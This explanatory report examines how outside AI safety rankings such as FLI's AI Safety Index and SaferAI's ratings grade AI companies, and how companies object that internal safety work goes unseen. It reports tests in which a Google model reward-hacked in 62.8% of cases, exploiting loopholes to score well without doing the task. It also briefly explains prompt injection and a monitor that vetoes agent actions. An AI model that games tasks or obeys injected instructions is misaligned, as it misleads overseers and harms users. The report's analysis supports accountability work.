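# How AI companies respond to outside safety rankings that leave out their internal safety work

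## How outside groups grade AI companies on safety

Nonprofits and independent researchers publish AI safety rankings, which compare and grade AI developers on how they manage the risks of their systems. The best known is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit, has issued since December 2024. These raters have no power to inspect companies. They rely on what companies publish and what journalists and academics report, and FLI also sends companies a voluntary questionnaire. Much safety work, such as tests with unpublished results or spending to prevent model theft, does not appear in these sources.

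Outside raters see only part of a company's safety work, and some companies say the grades miss much of what they do internally. Whether the companies are right depends first on how the raters arrive at a grade.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a campaigner as well as a rater. When the December 2025 grades came out, its president, MIT professor Max Tegmark, blamed a lack of regulation (Fortune, 2025). "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff," he said in the release for the July 2026 edition, quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). In the two-page summary of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), FLI says that competition may reward profit over safety and that it wants the index to create "reputational pressure" in the other direction.

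The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has published four editions of its AI safety index as of early October 2026. For the first, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), released that December, seven experts graded six companies. According to a United Nations University commentary, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came first with a C, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a D+. The July 2025 edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), covered seven companies and gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-. The December 2025 edition, also titled *AI Safety Index* (2025), added an eighth company. FLI calls the index biannual, and the latest edition is from July 2026.

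The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI; Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek from China; and Mistral from France. FLI chose them mainly by how strong their models were on a public leaderboard in April 2026, and required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition even though the company had no model in the top ten that month.

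Next come the indicators, the single items on which raters assess a company. There are 37 of them, and FLI sorts them into six domains, each of which receives one grade:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators) covers the tests a company runs on its current flagship models, including whether it lets outside experts test a model before release.
- Current harms (9) combines scores on public safety benchmarks with matters such as user privacy. Two indicators are new in this edition, one on serious incidents and one on military use.
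- Safety frameworks (4) concerns a particular kind of document. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold.
- Existential safety (4) asks whether a company has a credible plan for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities, and what research it does towards one.
- Governance and accountability (4) takes in a company's legal structure and its protection of whistleblowers.
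- Information sharing (10) rewards openness itself, along with a company's stance on regulation.

The last of these domains shows most clearly that FLI chooses what counts as good conduct. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. Another is whether the company filled in FLI's own survey. A developer that does excellent safety work in private could still lose marks on both.

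FLI's staff then gather the evidence, mostly from documents the companies have released. The most important is usually the system card (or model card), which a developer publishes with a new model to report how it tested the model and what it found. The staff also use research papers, benchmark results and news reports. To fill gaps, FLI emailed the companies a survey of 35 questions on 20 April 2026, nearly half of them about whistleblowing, and five of the nine companies replied. The grades count only evidence that was available by 3 June 2026. FLI arranges the evidence by indicator in grading sheets and marks which facts came from survey replies. It adds notes on domestic law for the Chinese companies, because a regulated firm may publish fewer voluntary pledges than an American one without doing less on safety.

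Seven outside volunteers graded the companies on the July 2026 panel, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. FLI says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. But the panellists are not neutral about AI. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth organisation that advocates regulation, and David Krueger called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". FLI acknowledges that the panellists' backgrounds shape their judgments.

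Each reviewer reads the sheets for the domains that match their expertise and gives every company a letter grade in each, based on an absolute standard rather than a curve. FLI doesn't set weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer may treat a lack of outside testing as decisive while another cares more about bug bounties (payments to people who find flaws). Because FLI keeps individual grades confidential, readers cannot tell which considerations determined a score. FLI averages the reviewers' grades to get each domain score, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score, so each domain counts equally no matter how many indicators it has. If reviewers weighed all indicators in a domain equally, each governance indicator would make up about 4% of a company's overall score and each information-sharing indicator less than 2%.

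The July 2026 grades came out as follows.

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
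| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The numbers follow the American grade-point scale, on which an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0 and so on down to 0 for an F, with 0.3 added for a plus and subtracted for a minus. Google DeepMind's six grades are C+, C, C, D, C- and B-, or 2.3, 2.0, 2.0, 1.0, 1.7 and 2.7, which average 1.95. FLI published 2.01. The two figures probably differ because FLI averages the underlying domain scores and converts them to letters only for display, with each letter's value being the minimum score for earning it. OpenAI's 2.28, for example, is a C because a C+ begins at 2.3, though FLI's running text gives a C+ for the same score, apparently by mistake. If so, the letters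 should always average less than the published score, and they do for all nine companies. Mistral's five Fs and a D- average 0.12 against a published 0.33, so at least one reviewer must have rated Mistral higher in some domain than its letter grades suggest.

OpenAI scored 2.31 in December 2025, which was a C+, and then fell by 0.03 to a C. If one of five reviewers gives a company a C instead of a B in one of the six domains, its overall score drops by about 0.03. Two reviewers had also left the panel in the meantime, and Trager had joined. The lower grade is therefore poor evidence that anything at OpenAI got worse. xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is far too large to dismiss in the same way, though two new indicators and the changed panel may account for some of it.

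### SaferAI and AI Lab Watch

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on risk management, grades only the text of each company's safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for SaferAI, scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who inside the company is responsible for this work. For each of the 780 pairings of a company with a criterion, the paper gives a score, the passages that support it, the reasoning and a suggested improvement. A reader who disagrees with a score can therefore find the exact sentence in dispute, which isn't possible with FLI's confidential letter grades.

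SaferAI's scores run from 0%, which means that a company's framework does not mention the principle, to 100%, which means exemplary treatment, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), which covered an earlier round of the ratings. Unlike FLI's weights, SaferAI's are fixed. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), a grid that uses SaferAI's scheme, divides decision-making into four criteria of equal weight. Anthropic scored 25% on naming a person who owns each key risk, 0% on having a management-level risk committee that meets regularly, 75% on its protocol for go/no-go decisions and 75% on its procedures for escalating incidents, for an average of 44%. Decision-making makes up a quarter of risk governance, and risk governance a quarter of the total, so each criterion carries about 1.6% of a company's final score.

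On the same four criteria, xAI received 40% and Google DeepMind 13%. xAI earned its higher score by writing down who owns which risk. Few people would conclude that it makes safety decisions three times as well as Google DeepMind, and FLI's reviewers gave it a D that month against Google DeepMind's C-. Siméon Campos, who founded SaferAI, gave a similar explanation for Google's low overall rating in 2025, saying that the company did some good safety research but made few solid commitments in its policies.

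In the December 2025 study, Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 51% if it matched the best existing practice among its peers on each criterion, which suggests that the low scores are not simply the result of impossible standards. (These scores predate a July 2026 update to SaferAI's ratings, which FLI's report mentions.) The first limitation the study lists is that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice, since a company may do more or less than it promises.

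FLI uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence for the safety frameworks domain, but FLI's own panel assigns the grades there. The two rankings are therefore not fully independent, so their agreement that Anthropic leads should count for a little less than if they were.

A third rater's scores show how much a ranking can depend on the weight given to each category. In July 2025, AI Lab Watch (2025), a website run by one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Anthropic 27%, Google DeepMind 21% and OpenAI 17%. FLI ranked OpenAI above Google DeepMind that month. On AI Lab Watch, OpenAI scored 32% for sharing information about risks and Google DeepMind scored 13%, but that category counted for only 8% of the total. Google DeepMind made up the difference in other categories, especially research that helps the wider field, which counted for 14%. It scored 56% there, and OpenAI scored 37%.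 If Stein-Perlman had given much more weight to sharing information about risks at the expense of research, OpenAI would have ranked above Google DeepMind on the same evidence.

### What the raters can see

Safety work can be sorted by who can see it. Some of it is public. Anyone can read a safety framework or a system card, and anyone with access to a model can run a benchmark on it, whether or not the developer cooperates. Outsiders can see other work only if they ask and the company agrees, as when it answers a rater's survey or lets a testing group try a model before release. The rest is known only inside the company unless an employee, a reporter or a court reveals it.

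Whistleblowing illustrates all three levels. Anthropic and OpenAI have published their whistleblowing policies. Google DeepMind and Meta had not, but FLI could still credit them because they gave details through the survey or had published something close to a policy, such as harassment rules with an anonymous hotline. FLI publishes survey replies in full, but neither the replies nor the policies show how safe engineers at these companies feel raising an alarm, and FLI admits that its focus on documents may undervalue safety culture.

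Spending to protect model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model, is the clearest example of safety work that outsiders don't see. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the developer's safeguards. FLI says it cannot assess this spending because companies rarely disclose it, so it looks instead at how they assess the cybersecurity risks their models pose. Those assessments are reasonable to grade, but grading them doesn't measure how well a company protects its weights. A company could carefully study whether its model helps hackers and still store the model insecurely, or do the reverse.

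FLI says in its section on limitations that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice because companies control what they disclose. It also has to take official reports as truthful because it cannot check them. Companies complain that good work earns no credit, but a grade can also be too high if a system card describes more thorough testing than took place.

The difficulty is greatest in risk assessment, where FLI wants to grade what companies have done but learns of it largely from what they have written. One indicator there covers human uplift trials, which measure how much an AI model increases people's ability to cause real harm. FLI reports that no company conducts these trials for the flagship models it looked at, but its evidence can show only that no company reported one. The difficulty hardly affects benchmark scores, which outsiders can measure themselves, and it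 doesn't affect most of the information-sharing domain, which assesses whether companies publish. It also matters little for SaferAI's percentages, as long as people read them as scores for documents.

FLI gives reviewers no rule for handling such blanks. In the governance domain, they had almost no information on DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, and all three received an F. Some reviewers wrote that there was "not much to evaluate", while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies.

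## The companies' case that rankings leave out their safety work

Google DeepMind has complained more openly than any other company that the rankings miss part of its safety work. It did so after each of the first two editions of FLI's ranking. Other companies praised their own work in general terms, objected to something else, or did not reply to reporters.

### What the companies said

In December 2024, after FLI's first panel gave Google DeepMind a D+, the company told IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, that its approach to safety "extends beyond what's captured". TIME covered the same grades but got no comment from any of the six companies, including Meta, which had received an F. Someone who read only TIME might have assumed that Google DeepMind accepted its grade.

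The fullest version of the complaint dates from 17 July 2025, when new ratings from FLI and SaferAI gave Google DeepMind a C- and 20% respectively. A spokesperson told TIME that the reports "don't take into account all of Google DeepMind's AI safety efforts" and left out some industry benchmarks. The spokesperson said that safety measures cover "a wide spectrum of potential mitigations". The Guardian's *AI firms ‘unprepared’ for dangers of building human-level systems, report warns* (2025) carried a shorter version that didn't mention benchmarks.

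Google DeepMind responded to two very different ratings, from SaferAI and FLI, with one statement. SaferAI deliberately rates only safety frameworks, so the complaint that rankings leave out companies' other safety work is clearly true of it. The complaint needs some evidence when made against FLI, which looks at much more and, according to TIME, had also given companies the chance to supply non-public information.

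Google's remark about benchmarks is the easiest part of its complaint to examine. Outsiders can run benchmarks themselves, so FLI could add a missing one without learning anything about what happens inside Google. In July 2026, FLI used four sets of benchmarks: two from Stanford, one called TrustLLM and one from the Center for AI Safety. It did not use AILuminate, which has more than 24,000 prompts and comes from MLCommons, an engineering consortium that Google helped to found. Google had singled out AILuminate in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary report on its risk management published three months before the complaint. Google may have had AILuminate in mind, though it didn't say so to TIME.

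By December 2025 FLI had raised Google DeepMind to a C, and the company did not repeat the complaint. It told Reuters it would "continue to innovate on safety and governance at pace with capabilities", according to *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows*, a Reuters story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. xAI sent what Reuters thought was an automated reply, "Legacy media lies", which contains no argument to assess. Six other companies did not immediately respond. They may only have missed the deadline, since an earlier version of the story, on LexisNexis, listed Google DeepMind among the companies that hadn't responded.

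OpenAI was one of the six, but it also commented on the December edition. The American Bazaar quoted a spokesperson who said that the company shares its safety frameworks, evaluations and research, invests heavily in safety research and "rigorously" tests its models. OpenAI was presenting itself as a company that publishes its work, which is almost the reverse of Google DeepMind's complaint.

Mistral, which had come last on its first appearance, responded to the July 2026 edition by arguing that FLI's method doesn't suit open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

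None of these outlets printed a reply from Anthropic, Meta or any of the Chinese developers to any edition, so the public case that the rankings are incomplete comes almost entirely from one company. The lack of replies doesn't mean the others agreed with the rankings. Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai all answered FLI's survey in 2026, so they were willing to engage with the rater even when they didn't comment to the press.

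### The internal work that Google describes

In the statements that the press quoted, Google DeepMind did not name any work that the raters had missed. It may have said more, because the versions in TIME and the Guardian differ, which suggests that the press cut its statements. Its parent company, Google, described its internal safety work in the G7 report and again in its *Progress Report* (February 2026). Here are some examples from the two documents, each with the closest indicator in FLI's July 2026 index.

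| What Google describes | What a rater still cannot tell | Closest FLI indicator |
|---|---|---|
| A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases | Whether it has ever blocked or delayed one | Risk governance |
| A red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) completed over 350 exercises on harmful content in 2025 | How many found serious flaws, and what Google changed | None specifically |
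| Outside groups test frontier models and report to internal governance groups | What they found, unless Google publishes it | Pre-deployment external safety testing |
| A simulated environment exposes AI agents to realistic attacks without using the live internet | How often the attacks worked | None specifically |
| A security team monitors Google's systems around the clock, with a dedicated group for insider threats | What it has caught | None |

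The best argument for Google DeepMind is that a rater who works from documents can't give credit for safety work the documents leave out. Two companies could publish nearly identical system cards even if one of them ran ten times as many tests, delayed two launches because of the results and pays people to guard against theft at night. The rater would give both companies the same grade.

If every company left out a similar amount of good safety work, the grades would all be somewhat low but the order would still be right. The order goes wrong when one company has much more unseen work than its rivals, as Google plausibly does because it is old and very large. According to its G7 report, Google has paid outsiders to find security flaws since November 2010, and it trains and stores its models on infrastructure that central security teams protect. Much of this work would never appear in a document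 about a particular AI model. Anthropic and OpenAI have little business apart from AI, so more of their safety work probably ends up in the documents that raters read.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) criticised Google DeepMind because it was unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of executives. Google had already written in its February report that its Launch Review forum approves model releases, so a body with some authority exists. But Google didn't say who sits on the forum or whether an executive can overrule it, which is what FLI wants to know. The same report describes an AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and Alphabet board members, which advises on the long-term risks and benefits of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. Google doesn't claim that the council can stop a launch.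 Google could answer FLI's question in a sentence or two, and the answer seems unlikely to help a hacker or a competitor.

Google's count of 350 red-team exercises leaves a similar gap. It shows that Google puts real effort into testing, across text, audio, images, video and AI agents, but it doesn't measure the results. A company could report 350 exercises whether its testers found almost no problems or found hundreds that it mostly ignored.

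Raters can see from Google's disclosures that outside groups tested its Gemini models, and who some of those groups were. For Gemini 1.5, an earlier model, outside groups that included a government body designed their own tests, according to Google's G7 report. Some worked on them full-time and others for a day or two a week. For Gemini 3, Google named three of its independent evaluators (Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode) and said that it had given the UK AI Security Institute early access. More detail about the amount of testing would not answer some of FLI's doubts. FLI holds that payment from Google DeepMind limits the testers' independence, and one of its reviewers noted that the company has no formal audit.

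Google's work on prompt injection and staged release is public, but FLI has no indicator specifically for either. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other material that an AI agent reads. To help guard against this when an agent browses the web in Chrome, a separate model that Google calls the User Alignment Critic reviews each action the agent proposes and vetoes any that don't match what the user asked for. The agent must also get the user's confirmation before it makes a payment. Google releases products in stages, first to its own staff, then to trusted outside testers, then to a small share of users. When Google DeepMind spoke of a "wide spectrum" of mitigations, it may have meant public work like this as much as anything secret.

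Outside tests lend some support to the point about prompt injection. After FLI's July edition, the AI safety start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker that compares models on 17 benchmarks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon resisted prompt injection better than any other model. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, respectively. A ranking that measured resistance to prompt injection would give Google credit that FLI's doesn't.

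But adding what a ranking has left out can lower a company's standing, including Google's, as well as raise it. Gray Swan also measured reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a smaller Google model, did this at a rate of 62.8%, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Both models are newer than the ones FLI graded, so these results can't show that its July grade was wrong.

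### Reasons for keeping safety work private

Google DeepMind did not tell the press why it keeps any of its safety work private. There are good reasons to keep some of it private, but they don't all apply to the same work.

The clearest reason to keep some safety work private is the risk of theft. FLI records that a hacking group called TeamPCP stole 450 repositories of Mistral's source code and training data. (Mistral confirmed a breach but said that its core systems and user data were unaffected.) If a company published a list of who can reach its model weights and which actions set off an alarm, hackers could steal the weights much more easily. Because FLI doesn't grade weight security, companies get no direct credit for guarding their weights extremely well and lose no marks for guarding them badly unless the failure becomes public.

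Published test results can help attackers too. Google's AI red team imitates real attackers, using what the company's threat analysts have learned about them. A detailed account of an attack that still works would show others how to carry it out. With ordinary software, a company can fix a flaw before publishing the details, and this works for some AI flaws as well. It is less effective when the same attack also works on other companies' models, or when the developer can reduce a weakness but not remove it.

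Some tests also have to stay secret to remain useful. AILuminate includes hidden prompts, presumably because a developer who had seen every question could train a model to pass without making it safer. The same concern applies to a company's own tests, which it may want to reuse on its next model.

Trade secrets are a harder case. One of FLI's indicators measures how openly a company describes its elicitation, the methods testers use to get a model's best performance on a dangerous task. Google says in its G7 report that it tries to give models suitable scaffolding for these tests, which is extra software that lets a model use tools or work through a long task. Good scaffolding also improves commercial products, so a company that disclosed all its elicitation methods would get a higher mark from FLI but would also give its rivals useful engineering knowledge.

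AI companies share some sensitive information with competitors. Google and other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed an agreement to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in what models can do. Google can therefore share details with a small group that would be dangerous or costly to publish. This sharing is itself safety work, but outside raters never see what is shared.

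Lawsuits give companies another reason for caution. In January 2026 a court unsealed filings in the New Mexico attorney general's case against Meta. According to FLI's summary, the filings alleged that Mark Zuckerberg approved letting minors use AI companions for romantic and sexual purposes despite repeated warnings from Meta's integrity staff. Meta called this account inaccurate and selective. A jury later ordered the company to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangering children. A company lawyer might conclude that internal warnings can become evidence for the other side and that public assurances about safety can create liability if they turn out to be false.

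Fear of lawsuits is an understandable reason for a company to keep safety work private, but a poor one for a rater to accept. Keeping an embarrassing warning secret mainly protects the company, whereas keeping an attack method secret also protects the public. A company that fears lawsuits would also withhold bad results more often than good ones, so the work it keeps private for legal reasons is probably worse on average than the work it publishes.

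All these reasons justify withholding details much better than they justify withholding totals. Google evidently saw no harm in publishing the number of its red-team exercises. It could probably also publish how many launches it delayed over safety in a given year, or how many serious flaws it fixed before release, without helping an attacker. None of these reasons would have prevented Google DeepMind from telling TIME, in general terms, what kind of work the raters had missed.

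### Mistral's objection about open-weight models

Mistral objected to FLI's framework itself and did not claim that FLI had missed secret work. It told AFP that the framework isn't suited to the way it develops models, according to the agency's story on NDTV, and it told Axios that the approach penalises open-source efforts. It said that because its models are open-weight, the businesses that use them "decide how they're fine-tuned and deployed" and can build in the safety controls they need.

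One FLI indicator that fits this objection closely assesses whether a developer prevents fine-tuning from disabling safeguards. Fine-tuning trains a model further on a smaller set of examples, which can weaken the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can inspect a customer's training examples, test the altered model and close the customer's account. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of these things once someone has downloaded the model, but before release it can try to make the safeguards harder to remove.

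Releasing a model openly also makes it harder for a company to meet some of FLI's other criteria. One indicator covers watermarking, which makes AI output detectable, but a person who runs a model on their own computer can often turn the watermark off. FLI's survey also asks whether a company can return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. Mistral could do that for a service it runs itself but not for copies that other people have downloaded.

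Mistral is right that parts of the method favour closed models, but that is not necessarily unfair. If anyone with modest skills can remove a model's safeguards, releasing it carries a real risk, and a safety ranking ought to count that risk even though the developer couldn't have prevented it. Mistral answers that customers add their own controls. That may well be true of a bank with a security department, but not of someone who downloads a model to misuse it.

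Many honest users also depend on what the developer built into the model. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, said that a third party who hosts an open-weight model needs to know that it has reasonable alignment "by default". iAfrica reports that Gray Swan found open-weight models generally more vulnerable to manipulation than closed ones. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst in the prompt-injection tests, where attackers compromised it 94.3% of the time. Gray Swan attacked the models directly, so its results don't depend on what companies publish. But the results don't settle the argument with Mistral, because Mistral says its customers can improve on a model's default behaviour.

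The objection also explains very little of Mistral's grade. If reviewers weighted the nine current-harms indicators equally, going from an F to an A on fine-tuning would add about 0.07 to Mistral's 0.33. Mistral would still be last, behind DeepSeek at 0.47. If Mistral had instead matched Anthropic's B- for the whole domain, its score would have risen by at most 0.5, and it would have come seventh of nine.

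The rest of the low score comes from the other five domains. FLI found no published safety framework or whistleblowing policy from Mistral and reported that its leaders consistently play down the risks of the most advanced AI. A company can write a framework, protect whistleblowers and invite outside testers whether or not it releases its weights. Outside testing before release arguably matters more for an open-weight model, since the developer cannot take it back.

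Other developers of open models also did better than Mistral. AFP notes that all three Chinese companies in the index produce open models, and FLI ranked Z.ai fifth, Alibaba Cloud sixth and DeepSeek eighth. (AFP's text swaps Z.ai and DeepSeek.) In current harms, Mistral got an F, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C-. The comparison is loose, because a company that releases some open models may keep its best one closed, but it suggests that openness alone does not lead to an F.

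Mistral has a stronger argument about the benefits of openness. Researchers can examine an open-weight model without permission, whereas a closed developer decides how much access they get. FLI gives only limited credit for this, through an indicator on support for outside safety research that includes access to models. Mistral also told Axios that it is dangerous to let a handful of companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else. FLI lists concentration of power among the harms its benchmarks don't capture. A rater who gave this danger more weight might well mark down some of the companies at the top of FLI's table.

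Tegmark did not respond to any of this in his comments to AFP. "We reached out many, many times," he said, but Mistral never answered the survey. That makes its objection less persuasive, though it doesn't show that the method suits open-weight models. The survey had six questions on outside testing before release and nine on safety practices, frameworks and teams, so Mistral could have explained how it tests a model that it can't recall and what safety controls its customers add.

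## The raters' case for grading what companies publish

Raters accept that companies do safety work outsiders never see, but argue that the public can't rely on it. Outsiders can't judge how good this work is or tell whether a company has stopped doing it. When a company publishes a commitment, anyone can later compare it with what the company did.

### Promises and research

Siméon Campos of SaferAI applied this reasoning to Google DeepMind in July 2025, saying it had scored only 20%, despite some good research, because its policies contain few firm commitments. He also told TIME that it was an "egregious failure" for Google to release its Gemini 2.5 model that year without sharing safety information.

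SaferAI's scoring rules follow the same logic, giving a framework more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider". Stelling and colleagues argue that staff, regulators and the public should be able to use a framework to examine a company's plans before a danger arises, which they can't do if the company has left the decision open. Google DeepMind's framework loses marks for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". In its framework, Meta commits more explicitly to monitoring models after release and to risk modelling, which is working out the steps by which a model could lead to a disaster. In December 2025 Meta scored 21%, one point ahead of Google DeepMind.

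A one-point difference means very little here. If all 65 criteria counted equally, moving a company from 25% to 50% on three of them would add more than a point, and SaferAI concedes that reasonable people could disagree about where to draw such lines. It is surprising that Meta comes close to Google DeepMind, because AI Lab Watch, which also counts safety research, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

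SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, drew on everything a company had published, including system cards and research papers. Meta scored 14%, and Google DeepMind scored twice that, according to Semafor. For the 2025 ratings SaferAI looked only at frameworks, and Meta overtook Google DeepMind. Meta may have earned some of its rise by writing a better framework. But when Campos said that Google scored low despite good research, that was partly because his organisation had stopped counting research.

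SaferAI had three reasons for the change. First, a paper or system card shows what a company did once, but doesn't commit it to doing the same again. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, for example, but if its current framework doesn't mention the practice, a rater can't tell whether Anthropic still does it. Second, system cards vary in detail, even between models from one company. Third, large companies publish more than small ones, so a rater who counts everything may reward volume and give large companies too much credit. Google DeepMind has the opposite complaint, that raters give it too little credit for its work.

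Published promises are beginning to have some legal force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Still, a company that writes that it "may" do something risks less under this law than one that writes that it "will". Raters therefore have good reason to reward the firmer wording, though company lawyers also have good reason to remove it.

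Anthropic has since changed some of its published safety commitments and kept others. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the company recalls hoping that its framework would act as "an internal forcing function", meaning that a written policy would put pressure on Anthropic itself. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the rewritten policy turned some of what Anthropic had presented as its own unconditional commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it will "strive to advance" these but does not promise to follow them alone. It still commits to other measures regardless of what competitors do, including a minimum level of protection for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

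Because Anthropic's old safety framework was public, anyone could see that the company had weakened it. One of FLI's reviewers wrote that the change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Raters want this kind of accountability, which a company that had never promised anything would have escaped. But publication did not prevent the change. Anthropic still received a B- for its safety framework, the best grade in that domain, so it was penalized less for weakening a published framework than Mistral and DeepSeek, which both got an F, were for having none.

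### Why SaferAI lowered Anthropic's score in 2025

SaferAI had already marked Anthropic down once for withdrawing a promise. Anthropic's policy had committed it to protect against insider threats, such as an employee stealing a model, by the time it released models as capable as Claude 4. Anthropic removed that commitment days before releasing Claude 4, which Campos told TIME was "very bad process."

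The withdrawn commitment explains only part of the lower score. SaferAI told TIME that some of the differences came from its method, which had become more detailed since October 2024. TIME doesn't report how much, but the ratings use 65 criteria, so a company that dropped from full marks to zero on one would lose about 1.5 points on average. The insider-threat change may have affected two or three criteria, though Anthropic probably didn't have full marks on any of them. If its score fell by much more than three points, most of the fall came from something else, most likely SaferAI's decision to stop counting research and system cards.

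Scores hardly changed once the method stayed the same. Between July and December 2025, Anthropic's score fell from 35% to 34%, and the largest change among the five companies TIME listed was xAI's drop from 18% to 16%. In August, xAI had replaced a draft framework with a final version that, according to Stelling and colleagues, no longer contained the draft's specific capability thresholds.

SaferAI's 2024 and 2025 ratings measured different things, so Semafor was wrong to write that SaferAI had run the "same analysis" in both years. The error would lead readers to conclude that Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's practices had got worse.

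### What the raters concede

FLI admits that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice, and its risk assessment grades show this. FLI says it placed Google DeepMind slightly behind Anthropic and OpenAI because Google DeepMind's model cards are less detailed. But the domain was supposed to be about testing, and a short model card can describe thorough tests. The effect was small, since all three companies got a C+.

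FLI tries to limit the problem by choosing indicators on which it can find meaningful differences between companies, so it has no indicator for spending on the security of model weights. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, chose instead to grade companies on whether they are preparing to protect their weights and code from even the most capable state hackers, and no company scored above 5%. Those scores may be right, because the standard is extremely demanding. But like FLI, he had little evidence, because he worked from public information and companies say little about their security, whether it is good or bad.

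Companies also earn credit for claims nobody has checked. FLI calls its inability to verify them a "significant limitation given the high stakes". SaferAI assumes companies will do what their frameworks say, so a company can score well by promising to use outside auditors and then choose ones who lack the expertise or independence to find anything. It can also set a danger threshold so high that no model reaches it. xAI promised in its framework to share its evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. A rating based only on the framework cannot deduct marks for that.

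FLI can look beyond what a company publishes when outsiders uncover something. Meta's published whistleblowing policy looked reasonable, but FLI's reviewers marked the company down because it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement that stops a former employee from criticising it. The policy would have earned full credit if nobody had reported the agreement. FLI calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", which is awkward because it grades companies mainly on documents. Its panel concludes that safety can no longer rest on self-governance and needs outside verification.

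A rater without inside access can still check whether a company's evidence supports its conclusion. If a company concludes in a system card that a model can't help a novice build a weapon, a reader can ask whether the tests described there would have revealed such an ability. In a June 2025 post, Stein-Perlman argued that companies' evaluation reports mostly don't support their claims. This kind of check catches weak reasoning in public documents, but it wouldn't catch invented results.

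### Whether scorecards reward paperwork

Critics say that scorecards reward companies for writing the right documents. SaferAI concedes that a company may do more or less than its framework promises, and it also accepts part of this criticism. Stelling and colleagues warn that public ratings may lead companies to make strong commitments mainly for the sake of their reputation.

G42, a technology company from Abu Dhabi, is a good test of the objection. It came third of twelve in SaferAI's December 2025 ratings with 24%, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. On risk governance it scored 38%, second only to Anthropic, while Google DeepMind scored 11%. SaferAI disclosed in a footnote to its paper that it had helped write G42's framework. A company advised by the people who wrote the grading criteria should score well on them, and the advice may also have improved the framework. But the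 score doesn't show whether G42 manages risk better than Google DeepMind does.

SaferAI defends its ratings by saying it chose criteria covering practices companies ought to document publicly. On this view, a low score means that the framework as written describes inadequate risk management, and if detailed promises expose a company to legal liability, that is the kind of accountability a framework is meant to provide. This is a good argument for publishing detailed frameworks, but it doesn't justify reading the scores as ratings of how safe the companies are, as many newspaper readers will.

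Raters also have a historical reason to grade what companies publish. "Initially, [the companies] weren't even writing down their plans," Campos told Semafor, and he called it a big step that many now do. Whether a company has a written plan is informative while some companies lack one, but less so once they all have one.

In the July 2026 index, FLI's reviewers gave four companies with no safety framework only a little credit for signing public safety commitments. One reviewer dismissed the commitments as "generic". Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got slightly more credit because they have dedicated safety teams, so the panel did give some credit for internal arrangements even when a company had published no framework.

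### When silence is a bad sign

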